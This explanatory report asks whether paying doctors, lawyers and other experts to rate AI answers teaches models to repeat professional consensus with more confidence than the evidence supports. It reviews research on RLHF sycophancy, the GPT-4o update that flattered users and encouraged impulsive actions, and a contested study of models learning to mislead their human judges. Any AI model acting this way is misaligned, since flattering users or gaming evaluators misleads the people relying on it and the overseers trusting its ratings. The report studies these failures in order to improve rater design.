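# Do expert raters teach AI models to flatter professional orthodoxy?

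## Why laboratories moved from crowd raters to experts, and what the worry is

Expert raters are doctors, lawyers, economists and other professionals whom AI laboratories pay to judge language models' answers. The laboratories use those judgements to train and test assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. When this kind of training became standard, in the early 2020s, most raters were crowd-workers with no special knowledge of the subjects they were judging. Assistants that learned from their approval agreed with users or praised their work at the expense of accuracy, a fault that researchers call sycophancy.

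Experts should be less likely than crowd raters to approve a wrong answer. But members of a profession also share opinions, some of which rest on weak evidence. A model rewarded for their approval could learn to repeat those opinions with more confidence than the evidence supports. People who build or evaluate expert panels need to weigh that risk against the gain in accuracy.

### How ratings become a reward

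A language model first learns to predict large amounts of text, and then usually learns to imitate sample answers. Neither stage measures which of two fluent answers is better, and nobody can write down a formula for that, but people can compare answers. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. So laboratories collect preference comparisons, in which a rater reads a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. Some raters are also asked how much better it is. Anthropic used an eight-point scale in its early work, but reduced each rating to a win or a loss for training. The winning answer may still be wrong, because a rater shown two wrong answers picks the one that is clearer, safer, or less wrong.

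The laboratory then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. (Some papers call it a preference model.) It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The standard formula for turning choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's score.

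Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the raters' actual choices as closely as possible. The reward model can then score answers that no human has read.

In the last stage, the assistant writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the assistant towards the kinds of answer that score well. There is usually a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A simpler way to use the scores is best-of-N sampling, in which the assistant writes N answers and the laboratory keeps the one with the highest score. With either method, someone has to decide how hard to push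 towards high scores, and this push is called optimisation pressure.

In this process, an answer is checked against the facts only if the rater checks it. If raters tend to choose long, confident or agreeable answers, the reward model gives points for those traits, whatever the raters' reasons were. In mathematics and programming, a laboratory can often replace the rater with an automatic check, such as a known solution or a test that the code must pass. Medicine, law and economics offer few such checks, so the reward there depends mostly on the raters' opinions.

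### What lay raters rewarded

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user asked "Are you sure?" A user who hesitantly suggested a wrong answer could lower a model's accuracy by up to 27%. Those models are long obsolete, but the paper's findings about the raters are more relevant today.

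"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analyzed 15,000 preference comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, including truthfulness, assertiveness and empathy, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choice. The features predicted 71.3% of the choices set aside for testing, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data, so the list missed little that was predictable. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

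So lay raters rewarded both truth and agreement, which does no harm until the two conflict. To test such conflicts, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one of them. For each pair of answers, five crowd-workers without internet access chose between one that explained the error and a persuasive one that endorsed it. The workers were not the users who held the misconception, so they had no pride at stake. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model behind Claude 2 had the same weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the persuasive falsehood above the explained correction 45% of the time. Across the whole set, it scored the falsehood above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time.

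The researchers also prompted a model to be sycophantic and used the Claude 2 reward model to select the best of 4,096 of its answers. On the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer still endorsed the error about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% when they used an ideal scorer that always favoured the truth.

The crowd-worker experiment has more to do with knowledge than with flattery. People who cannot check a claim fall back on how convincing it sounds, and a doctor or a lawyer should do better within their own field. Sharma and colleagues concluded that developers need methods that go beyond "unaided, non-expert human ratings". The works they cite in support are mostly about giving raters AI assistance, having models debate each other, or replacing human ratings with AI ones, rather than hiring experts. A laboratory that hires professionals no longer relies on non-experts, but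 its raters may still be unaided.

Sycophancy has persisted since the models of 2023. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user leans towards a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as their mathematical analysis predicts. Large laboratories' private reward models may perform better or worse.

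### The market for professional judgement

Medicine shows the change in hiring most clearly. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that OpenAI built HealthBench, a test of health answers, with 262 physicians practising in 60 countries. The physicians wrote a separate rubric, a list of criteria for scoring the answer, for each of the test's 5,000 conversations. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company's physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 model answers by June 2026. These physicians, who cover 26 specialties and 49 languages, assess whether an answer is accurate, clear and suitably cautious, and whether it should have urged the person more directly to seek care. Their comments then become rubrics and other evaluation criteria.

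OpenAI describes these rubrics as a way of measuring its models and does not say how much it also uses them in training. The difference may matter less than it seems, because if researchers keep the changes that raise a score and drop the ones that lower it, they are still optimising the models for that score, only more slowly.

Lawyers do similar work. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits experts for AI laboratories, lists a benchmark of 1,749 legal tasks in 24 practice areas, which attorneys built in partnership with the legal AI company Harvey. It grades finished work such as memos and redlined documents, and a crowd-worker would be unlikely to notice when a plausible memo is unsound. Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's current models, scores 27.4% on the benchmark.

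About 30,000 people worked for Mercor in early 2026, among them lawyers, doctors, financial consultants, cooks and osteopaths, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Mercor's clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It screens recruits through video interviews with an AI system. Some contractors write rubrics, a task the column compares to designing a bar exam, and clients use the rubrics to teach and grade models. Strict non-disclosure agreements cover the work, so outsiders cannot find out who sits on a given panel or what its members believe.

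By August 2026 Mercor was paying its contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Divided among 30,000 people, that is about $133 each per day, or an hour and a half of work at the average rate of $90 an hour listed on Mercor's website. If these figures cover the same people over the same period, most of these experts rate answers as a side job.

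Some advertised rates are much higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, says recruiters in October 2026 were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour and condensed matter physicists $170. Others are much lower. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's daily survey of openings, compared platforms over the four weeks to December 4, 2026. The median advertised rate for medicine and nursing ranged from $37 an hour on one platform to $180 on another, and for law from $20 to $141. Part of the gap exists because platforms hire in different countries, and advertised rates are not the same as earnings. Still, buyers who order "medical experts" at $37 an hour are probably not getting the same people as those who order them at $180.

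Crowd raters also remain in use. Experts make up only 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, according to PYMNTS.

### Agreeing with the user and agreeing with oneself

A rater can reward agreement because it supports the user, for example by seeming kind or sparing someone embarrassment. A model that learns from many such choices will flatter its users, a result this report calls crowd flattery. A rater may also choose an answer because it matches what the rater already believes. Shapira and colleagues call this self-agreement and identify it as a possible source of bias in preference data.

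The early data cannot distinguish a preference for answers that match the user's beliefs from a preference for answers that match the rater's. In Anthropic's interface, as Lambert describes it, the same person held the conversation and chose between the answers, so an answer that matched the user's beliefs also matched the rater's. The regression by Sharma and colleagues used data from that project and fits either explanation. Lambert mentions a question, inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, about whether the person who writes the prompt should also rate the replies. Separating the roles creates a practical problem, because a conversation of several turns has to continue in real time and somebody must choose the reply it continues from. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that separate raters would produce less sycophantic models, but they did not test this.

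A doctor who rates answers to a stranger's medical question knows the subject and didn't ask the question herself, so she has little reason to reward the stranger's mistake. Her own beliefs can still affect her ratings, however. Strangers on the internet hold varied views on a medical question, and some of their errors cancel out. Doctors have had similar training and read similar guidelines, so their beliefs are more likely to be similar.

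Suppose the evidence on a question is evenly balanced, so each answer should win half the time, but the panel picks the answer it agrees with in 75% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives that answer a lead of 1.1 points. Collecting ten times as many comparisons from the same people would measure the lead more precisely but would not shrink it.

The resulting fault is orthodoxy flattery, which means favouring the expert raters' shared view more strongly than the evidence warrants. Crowd flattery follows the user, and Shapira and colleagues note that the bias they describe can push a model towards opposite sides of the same topic depending on who is asking. Orthodoxy flattery would push the model the same way whatever the user thinks. Researchers usually test for sycophancy by changing the user's stated opinion and checking whether the answer changes, and a model with this fault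 could easily pass by giving everyone the same overconfident reply.

Agreeing with experts is not a fault in itself. When a person with a common cold asks for antibiotics, for example, doctors agree that the drugs will not help, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. A physician who prefers the answer that says this may do so partly because it matches her own belief, but the evidence supports that belief, so the reward model learns something true. An assistant that sides with the doctors here is showing warranted deference, and it would be worse to present "both sides".

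A healthy man of sixty might ask a model whether he should have a routine PSA test, a blood test that screens for prostate cancer. Screening can prevent some deaths from the disease, but it also finds tumours that would never have caused harm, and treating those can leave a man incontinent or impotent. Competent doctors weigh these outcomes differently, partly because they interpret the trials differently and partly because the answer depends on what the patient minds most. If every rater on the panel happens to favour screening, an answer that firmly recommends the test will tend to be rated above one that sets out the choice, and the reward model will learn to treat the panel's opinion as medical fact. A panel that opposed screening would bias the reward model the other way.

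Most questions lie somewhere between the cold and the PSA test, so orthodoxy flattery is a matter of degree. An assistant can flatter orthodoxy even when the orthodox view is correct. If the evidence makes the professional consensus 80% likely to be right, an assistant should convey roughly that much confidence, and it defers too much if it treats the question as settled.

Good rating instructions could help by having physicians look for answers that may sound too confident, as OpenAI's do, and by giving points for admitting uncertainty. But the physicians also decide which questions count as uncertain, and they may not think to doubt a belief their whole profession holds. A panel drawn from 60 countries gives some protection against the habits of one national medical system, but less against an error that doctors everywhere learned from the same textbooks.

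A panel from the same profession cannot easily catch the problem afterwards either. OpenAI reports a comparison in which physicians wrote answers to health questions with unlimited time and internet access, and a separate panel of physicians compared them with answers from several models. The comparison covered 3,500 responses, and the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than the physicians'. This is good evidence that the model writes answers that doctors consider good. But if both groups of physicians shared a mistaken view, the panel would not have marked down an answer for repeating it.

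## Where experts are more accurate, and where they are wrong together

Whether professional raters are worth their price depends on what a laboratory asks them to judge. Agreement among doctors is excellent evidence on some questions and almost none on others, and a training set usually contains both. This section sorts the questions into four kinds.

When experts agree on a checkable fact, they are nearly always right, and when one of them makes a mistake, a colleague can catch it. For example, any pharmacist can confirm in a reference book that grapefruit juice raises blood levels of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug.

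On other questions, the evidence is settled but practice lags behind it. For decades, surgeons treated arthritis of the knee by washing out the joint and trimming damaged cartilage. In 2002, Bruce Moseley and colleagues published a trial that gave 180 patients either the real operation or a sham one that only cut the skin. Over two years, patients who had the real operation reported no less pain. Surgeons kept operating, and in 2017 an international panel writing in the BMJ strongly recommended against the procedure for nearly everyone with a degenerative knee. If a laboratory had recruited knee surgeons as raters in 2005, many would probably have favoured the operation, and their agreement would have reflected what they learned before the trial.

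Schools of thought within a field also disagree. Economists, for example, dispute whether raising the minimum wage puts many low-paid workers out of work. Much of their argument is about method, such as which places can fairly be compared with the one that raised its wage. Competent economists on both sides have read the same studies, so agreement among ten economists from one department mostly reflects whom the AI lab recruited.

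Finally, some questions depend on values. A woman of 85 with advanced cancer may have to choose between chemotherapy, which could add a few months but make her ill for most of them, and care that only relieves her symptoms. An oncologist can estimate the added months and the side effects far better than she can. But oncologists have no special knowledge of how much those months are worth to her, so their agreement about it is evidence only of what oncologists value.

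Many prompts mix these kinds. The PSA screening question in the previous section involves facts about the test, a dispute over how to interpret the trials, and the patient's own priorities. It is often better for an AI lab to sort the individual claims in an answer, or the individual items in a rubric, than whole prompts.

### What professionals notice

Lay raters have trouble spotting a bad medical answer. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked four physicians to grade 150 answers that GPT-3, an early language model, had given to patients' questions. They classed 44% of the answers as low in accuracy, broadly those that most of the four doubted or rejected. The researchers then showed 96 members of the public a selection of the answers, mixed with doctors' answers and with no sources named. The participants called 95% of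 the high-accuracy answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones, and 81% of the doctors' own. A reward model trained on these judgements would have had only the eight-point gap between high- and low-accuracy answers to learn about accuracy from. The study can't show how often the physicians were wrong, because it used their grades to define accuracy.

Lay raters may also want the wrong thing from a doctor. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) describes a study in urban India whose participants read conversations with two chatbots, one that prescribed medicine and one that advised rest. Participants with less education tended to prefer the first, and one person called the second "too passive". Those with more education tended to prefer the second. Because the split followed general education, a laboratory might get part of the benefit of doctor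 raters from well-educated lay raters, at a lower price.

Omissions are harder still for a lay rater to spot. If an answer correctly describes a drug's benefits but leaves out a dangerous interaction, nothing in the text shows that it is missing. AI judges do not yet save experts much of the work of finding omissions. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compared AI judges with clinicians who had marked what was missing from medical answers. The judges distinguished complete from incomplete answers at or slightly above chance. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers with the judges' help, clinicians would still have had to read more than 90% of all the answers.

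A better-known experiment suggested that training makes errors harder for people to catch, but its result has not held up well. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs. The story answers were judged by 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per question. The programs were judged by ten computer science or electronic engineering students, who had ten minutes each. After the training, the judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, although hardly any more of them were correct. The share of wrong story answers that the judges accepted rose from 41% to 65% after training with one reward model, and from 47% to 70% with another.

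In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reported serious bugs in that experiment. The code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. It also left the story out of the reward model's input, so the reward could hardly depend on the truth. They reran one of the story experiments with full stories and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the human evaluation. They think the risk is plausible but that the original paper probably overstated it.

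One of the original figures, the judges' error rate before any reinforcement learning, depends less on the faulty training. The judges were wrong about more than 40% of the story answers, compared with about half if they had guessed. Three minutes was too short to check a claim against a passage of several thousand words, and a professional with the same time limit might not do much better.

### Where expertise changes less

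Experts also make mistakes in their own field, and a well-presented wrong answer can mislead them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources and could revise their own. Seeing the AI system's answers raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, because they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned only 23 right ones.

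When a physician had the right answer and the AI system had a wrong one, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support the system, but in only 8 of 23 cases if at least one seemed to. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the more tempting errors may have come with more convincing sources. Still, expert raters also read answers with citations, and they could be misled in the same way.

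Professionals may agree with everyone else when a question is more about manner than fact. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) showed 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists answers to real questions from an online counselling forum. Some answers came from therapists and some from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. Both groups generally rated the AI answers higher on qualities including clarity and respect, and the therapists also found them more professionally acceptable. The sample of therapists was small, and those who wrote the forum answers may not have been doing their best work. Even so, most of the therapists who rated the answers were extremely unlikely to recommend an AI model for the kind of advice that a therapy session provides. Their ratings of single answers did not capture that reluctance, so a reward model trained on the ratings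 could not have learned it.

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) provides the most direct evidence on what changes when experts replace a crowd. Jha analysed MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 preference comparisons in which two crowd-workers and two screened experts judged each pair of answers. The analysis focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowd-workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs, counting ties, and picked opposite winners on 9.2%. These were probably the easier pairs, so the rate of opposite winners may be higher overall.

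Changing one label in eleven could matter for a reward model, which learns from individual comparisons. It did not affect the ranking of the six AI models in the dataset, because the differences mostly cancelled out. A laboratory that looked only at the ranking might conclude that its choice of raters made no difference. Jha estimates that with ten models, a change of raters would change the rank of at least one model 86% of the time.

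MultiPref has no answer key, so Jha's analysis cannot establish which group was right more often. In a second dataset, Jha compared a benchmark's authors with experts they recruited. The two groups picked opposite winners on 8.5% of the pairs where each group agreed internally. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but replacing one group of knowledgeable people with another may change the labels about as much as replacing crowd-workers with experts. Jha also found that three AI judges agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by about 4 to 7 percentage points. A laboratory that uses an AI judge to extend a small set of expert ratings could therefore end up with the crowd's preferences again.

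### The GPT-4o episode

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model and began withdrawing it within days. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

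Before OpenAI launched the update, its automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI weighed this vague complaint against the encouraging results and launched the update. It later described the launch as "the wrong call" and promised to let such judgements block a release even when the results look good.

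The episode is good evidence that users' approval can mislead a laboratory and that experienced testers can notice something that users' clicks don't show. But the testers were model designers who knew OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. They were not doctors or economists judging claims in their own field, so the episode offers little evidence about how accurate a professional panel would be. It does suggest that hiring experts may achieve little if the laboratory then gives user feedback too much weight in the final reward.

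### What a physician's score measures

HealthBench, OpenAI's test with physician-written rubrics, gives professional judgement a more formal role. One of the dimensions it scores is accuracy, which *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for AI models, describes as covering "Factual correctness and alignment with medical consensus". On most questions the facts and the consensus agree, as they do for antibiotics and the common cold. On the knee operation in 2005 they would have differed, and a single score for both could not have shown whether an answer matched the facts or the consensus. HealthBench also gives credit for suitable hedging when medical knowledge is uncertain.

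Many of the criteria the physicians apply concern what a good answer ought to do, rather than matters of fact. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements in which 186 of the physicians decided whether an answer met a given criterion. They had three AI models classify the criteria, and a majority of the models labelled about 70% of them normative in this sense. The models agreed only moderately, so the figure is rough. Physicians' views may deserve extra weight on some of these criteria, such as when to send someone to an emergency department. Others, such as how much detail a worried patient wants, are partly for patients to decide.

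The physicians disagreed with one another on 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas used labels that other physicians had attached to the prompts to test whether disagreement was more common where medicine itself is unsettled. When a prompt left out information or was ambiguous, the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high as when there was no uncertainty. When the medical evidence itself was uncertain, the odds were the same as when there was no uncertainty, so a laboratory could not use disagreement to find medicine's contested questions.

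A harmless explanation is that doctors can agree that an answer should express uncertainty without agreeing about the underlying medicine. They may also have learned the same convention for handling it, good or bad. The data cannot separate the two explanations, but either way, a laboratory should not assume that a question is settled because its raters agree.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4, working inside a version of ChatGPT for medical staff, scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional, the successor to HealthBench. Answers written by doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. The test is deliberately hard, and about a third of its examples come from doctors who were trying to expose weaknesses in the models. One explanation for the gap is that doctors can recognise a good point in someone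 else's answer more easily than they can remember to include it in their own, which would be a reason to employ them as raters instead of writers. Another is that a longer answer has more chances to meet the criteria. The score doesn't establish that the criteria are right under either explanation.

*GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing medical benchmark, criticises HealthBench because HealthBench's physicians wrote and weighted each criterion by hand, without a formal link to the strength of the medical evidence. GAPS instead generates its criteria automatically from clinical guidelines, using GRADE, a standard system for rating the strength of evidence, so readers can trace a criterion back to its basis. But committees of the same profession write the guidelines, which can also be out of date, so this method still relies on professional opinion, though from a more careful group than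 a hired panel.

### Wrong answers in expert-written tests

Experts also make plain factual errors. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions that specialists in many subjects wrote to test AI models. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an audit of the exam's 202 text-only physics questions. The auditors attributed errors to the benchmark itself in 86 of them, or 43%. When they removed those questions, the average score of GPT-5.6-Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, rose from 47% to 79%. They also found errors in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which experts in condensed matter theory wrote.

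Other subjects have similar problems. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, which builds AI research tools, judged about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers wrong or misleading based on the published literature. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, later ran its own check and put the rate at 18%. The exam's expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and were not required to check the answer fully.

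These percentages do not measure how often experts are wrong in general, because the exam's makers kept only questions that leading AI models of the time had failed. If the answer key was wrong, a model that answered correctly appeared to fail, so the filter kept questions with faulty keys along with hard ones. Reward training has a milder version of this problem. As models improve, experts' own mistakes will account for a growing share of the answers they mark wrong. In the physics audit, the first pass rejected 98 questions, and the auditors eventually blamed the model for only eight of them.

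Errors of this sort are mostly individual, such as a slip in a calculation or a misremembered paper. A second specialist with enough time can find many of them, so a laboratory can reduce them by paying for more careful checking.

### Practices that trials overturned

A second specialist is much less useful when the whole profession has learned the same mistake. The best evidence that this happens comes from medical reversals, in which a good trial contradicts an established practice. For a 2013 survey of reversals, Vinay Prasad and colleagues read every original article the New England Journal of Medicine published from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 that tested a practice already in use. The results contradicted the practice in 146 of these articles (40%), supported it in 138 (38%), and were inconclusive in the rest.

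The survey's 40% figure cannot be extended to everything doctors agree on, because the practices researchers test are not a random sample. A trial is expensive, and an ethics committee will normally approve one only if there is real doubt about which treatment is better. Nobody runs a trial, for example, to find out whether people with type 1 diabetes need insulin. Editors of a leading journal may also prefer surprising results, which would raise the share of reversals among the trials they publish.

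Suppose, using invented numbers, that doctors follow 1,000 practices and have doubts about 100 of them. If 40 of the doubtful practices and 45 of the other 900 are wrong, then 85 of the 1,000 are wrong, or 8.5%. But researchers who test only the doubtful ones will report a reversal rate of 40%.

Of the 85 mistakes, 45 are in practices that nobody doubts and so nobody tests, and the reversal rate doesn't count them. In fields where trials are rare or impossible, as in much of law and economics, such errors can last a long time without anyone finding out.

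The survey shows that shared errors are common enough to matter. In ten years, a single journal published 146 articles in which a practice that doctors had adopted failed when it was tested. Even a large panel of doctors, if recruited shortly before one of those trials, would probably have marked down an answer that questioned the practice.

### How far "orthodoxy is usually right" goes

A defender of expert panels can argue that professional consensus is right far more often than its critics are. An assistant that always sided with the profession would make some mistakes, but fewer than one that followed popular opinion or tried to work out for itself when the profession was wrong. Someone who overrules doctors because of a few famous reversals will usually get worse medical care.

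For checkable facts, the defender is right. A laboratory that needs to know whether two drugs interact should ask a pharmacist and reward the answer the pharmacist confirms. The remaining risk is carelessness, and the remedy is to give the rater sources and enough time. Even here, the benefit may shrink as models improve. If both answers in a comparison state the interaction correctly, the pharmacist will choose between them on other grounds, such as tone, emphasis or how confidently each treats a disputed point. Even if the consensus is right on 95% of all questions, the difficult questions it gets wrong will make up a larger share of the comparisons the reward model still learns from.

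When practice lags behind the evidence, there is at first a strong presumption in favour of the consensus, but a few good trials can outweigh it. Suppose that 90% of established treatments work, and that a large trial will find no benefit 95% of the time if the treatment is useless and 10% of the time if it works. After one trial that finds no benefit, the chance that the treatment works falls from 90% to about 49%. After a second, independent trial with the same result, it falls to about 9%. The doctors' agreement is not a reason to raise that figure, because the initial 90% already accounts for it, unless they have studied the new trials and have a specific reason to reject them.

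So on these questions, a rater who has just read both trials can offer a useful opinion about their quality, but one who relies on training from fifteen years ago is mostly repeating the presumption.

The defence is weaker still when schools of thought disagree, because there may be no single orthodoxy to defend. If most economists favour one view of the minimum wage, that is some evidence for it. But the minority has seen the same data, and the majority may be as large as it is partly because of which departments train the most students or which methods journals prefer. A majority on a panel of twenty is even weaker evidence, since it could easily result from recruiting raters through one another's recommendations. When experts are divided in this way, an answer that describes the dispute is usually more accurate than one that sides with most of the panel.

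On questions of value, "usually right" has no clear meaning. Experts may still agree with each other more than lay people do, and a laboratory could mistake that agreement for accuracy. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 graduates of creative writing programmes and 516 general readers to compare short literary passages by people and by AI models. When the models had worked from ordinary instructions, the graduates strongly preferred the human writing, while the general readers thought the AI writing was better. The graduates also agreed with each other more about quality, scoring 0.41 to the general readers' 0.08 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

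The trained readers were not guessing, and they may well have noticed clichés that the others missed. But they had studied in similar programmes, and members of their own group had written the human passages, although nobody judged their own work. Their agreement is good evidence of what writers with that training admire. Such a panel is suitable for a laboratory that wants to please literary editors, but a laboratory that wants to please most readers should probably ask a broader sample of them.

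A model could also learn to satisfy the trained readers' preference. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors, the trained readers chose its passages over the human ones for quality about 58% of the time, and general readers did so about 70% of the time.

In medicine, this is a reason to divide the work between doctors and patients. Doctors can judge whether an answer describes the effects of chemotherapy correctly, and patients can judge whether it leaves them room to decide. Somebody still has to choose which parts of an answer go to which group. If that person is also a doctor, they may mistake an outdated practice for a checkable fact and ask the doctors to confirm it. Automatic sorting can't yet replace that person. When Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which HealthBench cases the physicians would disagree on, simple features such as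 the length of an answer did only slightly better than chance, and a numerical representation of the full text did no better than chance.

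## Choosing the experts and showing them the answers

Once a laboratory has decided which questions need experts, it has to choose the experts, show them answers and tell them what to look for. Each step can bias the ratings toward one school of thought without anyone intending it. Few researchers have studied this among people who rate AI answers, so the best evidence comes from older kinds of expert judgement: medical panels, surveys of economists and peer review at scientific journals.

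### Who ends up on the panel

A recruiter can check a licence, a degree or years of practice in a few minutes. These checks keep out people who know too little, but they don't show which side a candidate takes in the profession's disputes. A trial task can even favour one side. If the recruiter compares each candidate's ratings with a senior colleague's, a candidate who disagrees with the colleague on a contested question looks the same as one who has made a mistake.

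Candidates also choose whether to take part. For *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*, Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007) invited 2,000 general practitioners (GPs) and 410 mental health professionals in England to rate, by post, mental health treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy. Only 7.2% of the GPs took part, compared with 16.8% of the mental health professionals, perhaps because people are more willing to answer questions about their own kind of work.

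Suppose that two schools of thought each make up half of a profession and respond to a recruiter at those two rates. The keener school will fill 70% of the places. If a trial task then passes 90% of its recruits and 60% of the other school's, its share of the raters rises to 78%. On a question with evenly balanced evidence, where every rater picks their own school's answer, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the keener school's answer a lead of about 1.25 points, even though the profession is evenly split.

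Medical appropriateness panels offer some evidence of how much a panel's membership affects its ratings. In the RAND/UCLA method, nine clinicians and academics judge when a procedure is worth doing. According to Coulter, Elfenbaum and colleagues (2016), in *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*, the panellists read a review of the research, then score a long list of patient types, or "indications", from 1 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They score every indication alone, then again after a meeting. The procedure is rated appropriate for a type of patient if the median score is 7 or more without serious disagreement, inappropriate if the median is 3 or less, and uncertain if it falls in between.

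Coulter et al. (1995), in *Impact of varying panel membership on ratings of appropriateness in consensus panels*, compared two such panels on spinal manipulation for low back pain. One had both medical doctors and chiropractors, and the other had only chiropractors. The chiropractors-only panel was more likely to rate manipulation as appropriate. But both panels were more likely to call an indication inappropriate than appropriate, so the chiropractors did not simply approve their own trade.

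*Effect of panel composition on physician ratings of appropriateness* (Herrin, Etchason and colleagues, 1997) compared the scores that surgeons and other physicians gave on a single nine-member panel. The panel rated how appropriate surgery was for 782 indications related to an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery that can burst. The three vascular surgeons, who perform the operation, gave an average score of 5.1, and the other six physicians gave 4.5. The panel also rated whether surgery was necessary for 221 indications, and there the averages were 6.8 and 5.8. The average appropriateness score for all nine members works out at 4.7, which obscures the difference between the two groups, whereas a panel of nine surgeons who scored like those three would have averaged 5.1.

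The surgeons also agreed more closely with the guidelines that vascular surgeons' societies had issued. They may have known better than the others how well the operation goes when a skilled surgeon performs it. They also earned their living from it, and some may have chosen the specialty because they already believed in it. The scores are consistent with all of these explanations, so they show how much the choice of raters matters but not who was right.

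Only nine people scored the 782 indications, so this comparison is less solid than it looks. Carpenter and colleagues point out that much research in this field treats every rating as independent, which understates the uncertainty. In their own experiment, 346 clinicians in 20 groups rated 64 scenarios on a nine-point scale, and the analysis accounted for repeated ratings by the same person. Profession still made the largest difference. For patients with chronic fatigue syndrome, GPs rated cognitive behavioural therapy about 1.2 points lower than mental health professionals did, and antidepressants about 0.3 points higher.

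Part of that gap may come from how the researchers recruited participants. They found some of the mental health professionals through the British Association of Behavioural and Cognitive Psychotherapists, whose members may well favour cognitive behavioural therapy. An AI laboratory that asked such an association for "mental health experts" would get people with excellent credentials who tend to prefer the same treatment.

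*A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) drew on 22 studies that compared members within groups and 30 that compared whole groups. Specialty was the only characteristic with a clear effect, and people who perform a procedure tended to rate it more favourably. The reviewers found no clear pattern by country, so an international panel could still lean one way if most of its members performed the same procedures. People whose own work was subject to a performance standard were also more critical of it. Lawyers rating advice on when a person can manage without a lawyer might be similarly critical.

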